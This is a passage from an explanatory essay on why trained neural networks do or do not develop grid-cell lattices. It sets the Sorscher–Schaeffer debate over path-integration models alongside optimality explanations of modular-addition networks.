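The networks also failed to reproduce the brain's modules. Nearly every network had a single spacing, which increased with the width of the target bumps. The formula implies this, since doubling both widths doubles the spacing. The spacing therefore reflects a setting that the researchers chose and is not a prediction about the brain.

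### The reply and later tests

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues defend the theory as an account of when and why grid cells appear. The conditions they identify include non-negative activity and targets with a trough. They also report that trained networks fit grid cell recordings significantly better than hand-designed models do.

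This is a fair defence of the pattern-formation theory, which does not predict lattices for coordinates or simple bumps. But it means that tracking position is not enough to produce grid cells. Explaining grid cells in animals this way also requires evidence that the brain trains its neurons on suitable targets, and the variety of real place cells counts against this. Meeting the theory's conditions does not guarantee lattices either, since the tuned targets in the fourth row rarely produced them.

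The better fit to recordings is also hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues compared published scores for several network designs and found that those with more varied activity better predicted the activity of mouse neurons, though they describe this evidence as preliminary. Varied activity gives a statistical model more distinct signals to combine, which can improve the fit whether or not the network works like a brain.

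The disagreement continued in two 2023 papers by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* argued that networks almost never learn grid-like units unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* tested the theory and concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

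### Why one explanation did better

Both explanations rely on symmetry. In modular addition, the symmetry belongs to the task, because increasing a by one always moves the answer one step around the circle. In most of these studies, each number has its own input and output, so the researchers did not supply the circle. In the grid cell models, the symmetry came from the targets, which were identical bumps spread evenly over the area. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the bumps unequal, the lattices disappeared but the networks could still do the task.

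Varying the setup was therefore the decisive control for grid cells. A single network that tracks position without grid cells refutes the strict task-demand explanation. The proportion of networks that have them matters less, since it depends on which designs the researchers chose to include. In terms of the contravariance principle, path integration is too easy a task to limit networks to one solution.

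For modular addition, the main support for the explanation comes from deriving the optimum. The approach also succeeded on other tasks, so Morwani and colleagues are unlikely to have tailored their measure to one result. Varying the setup showed that the explanation accounts for single-frequency neurons better than for the number of frequencies a network uses.

An optimality explanation of grid cells may still work if its requirements are more demanding. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the brain's position code must also distinguish a very large number of places and correct its own errors, among other things. These requirements are plausible, but each needs evidence beyond the fact that it produces lattices.

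The older, hand-designed models predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship in different environments and during sleep, and later experiments confirmed this. These results support the models' account of how the brain produces the lattice, but they don't show why the brain has one.
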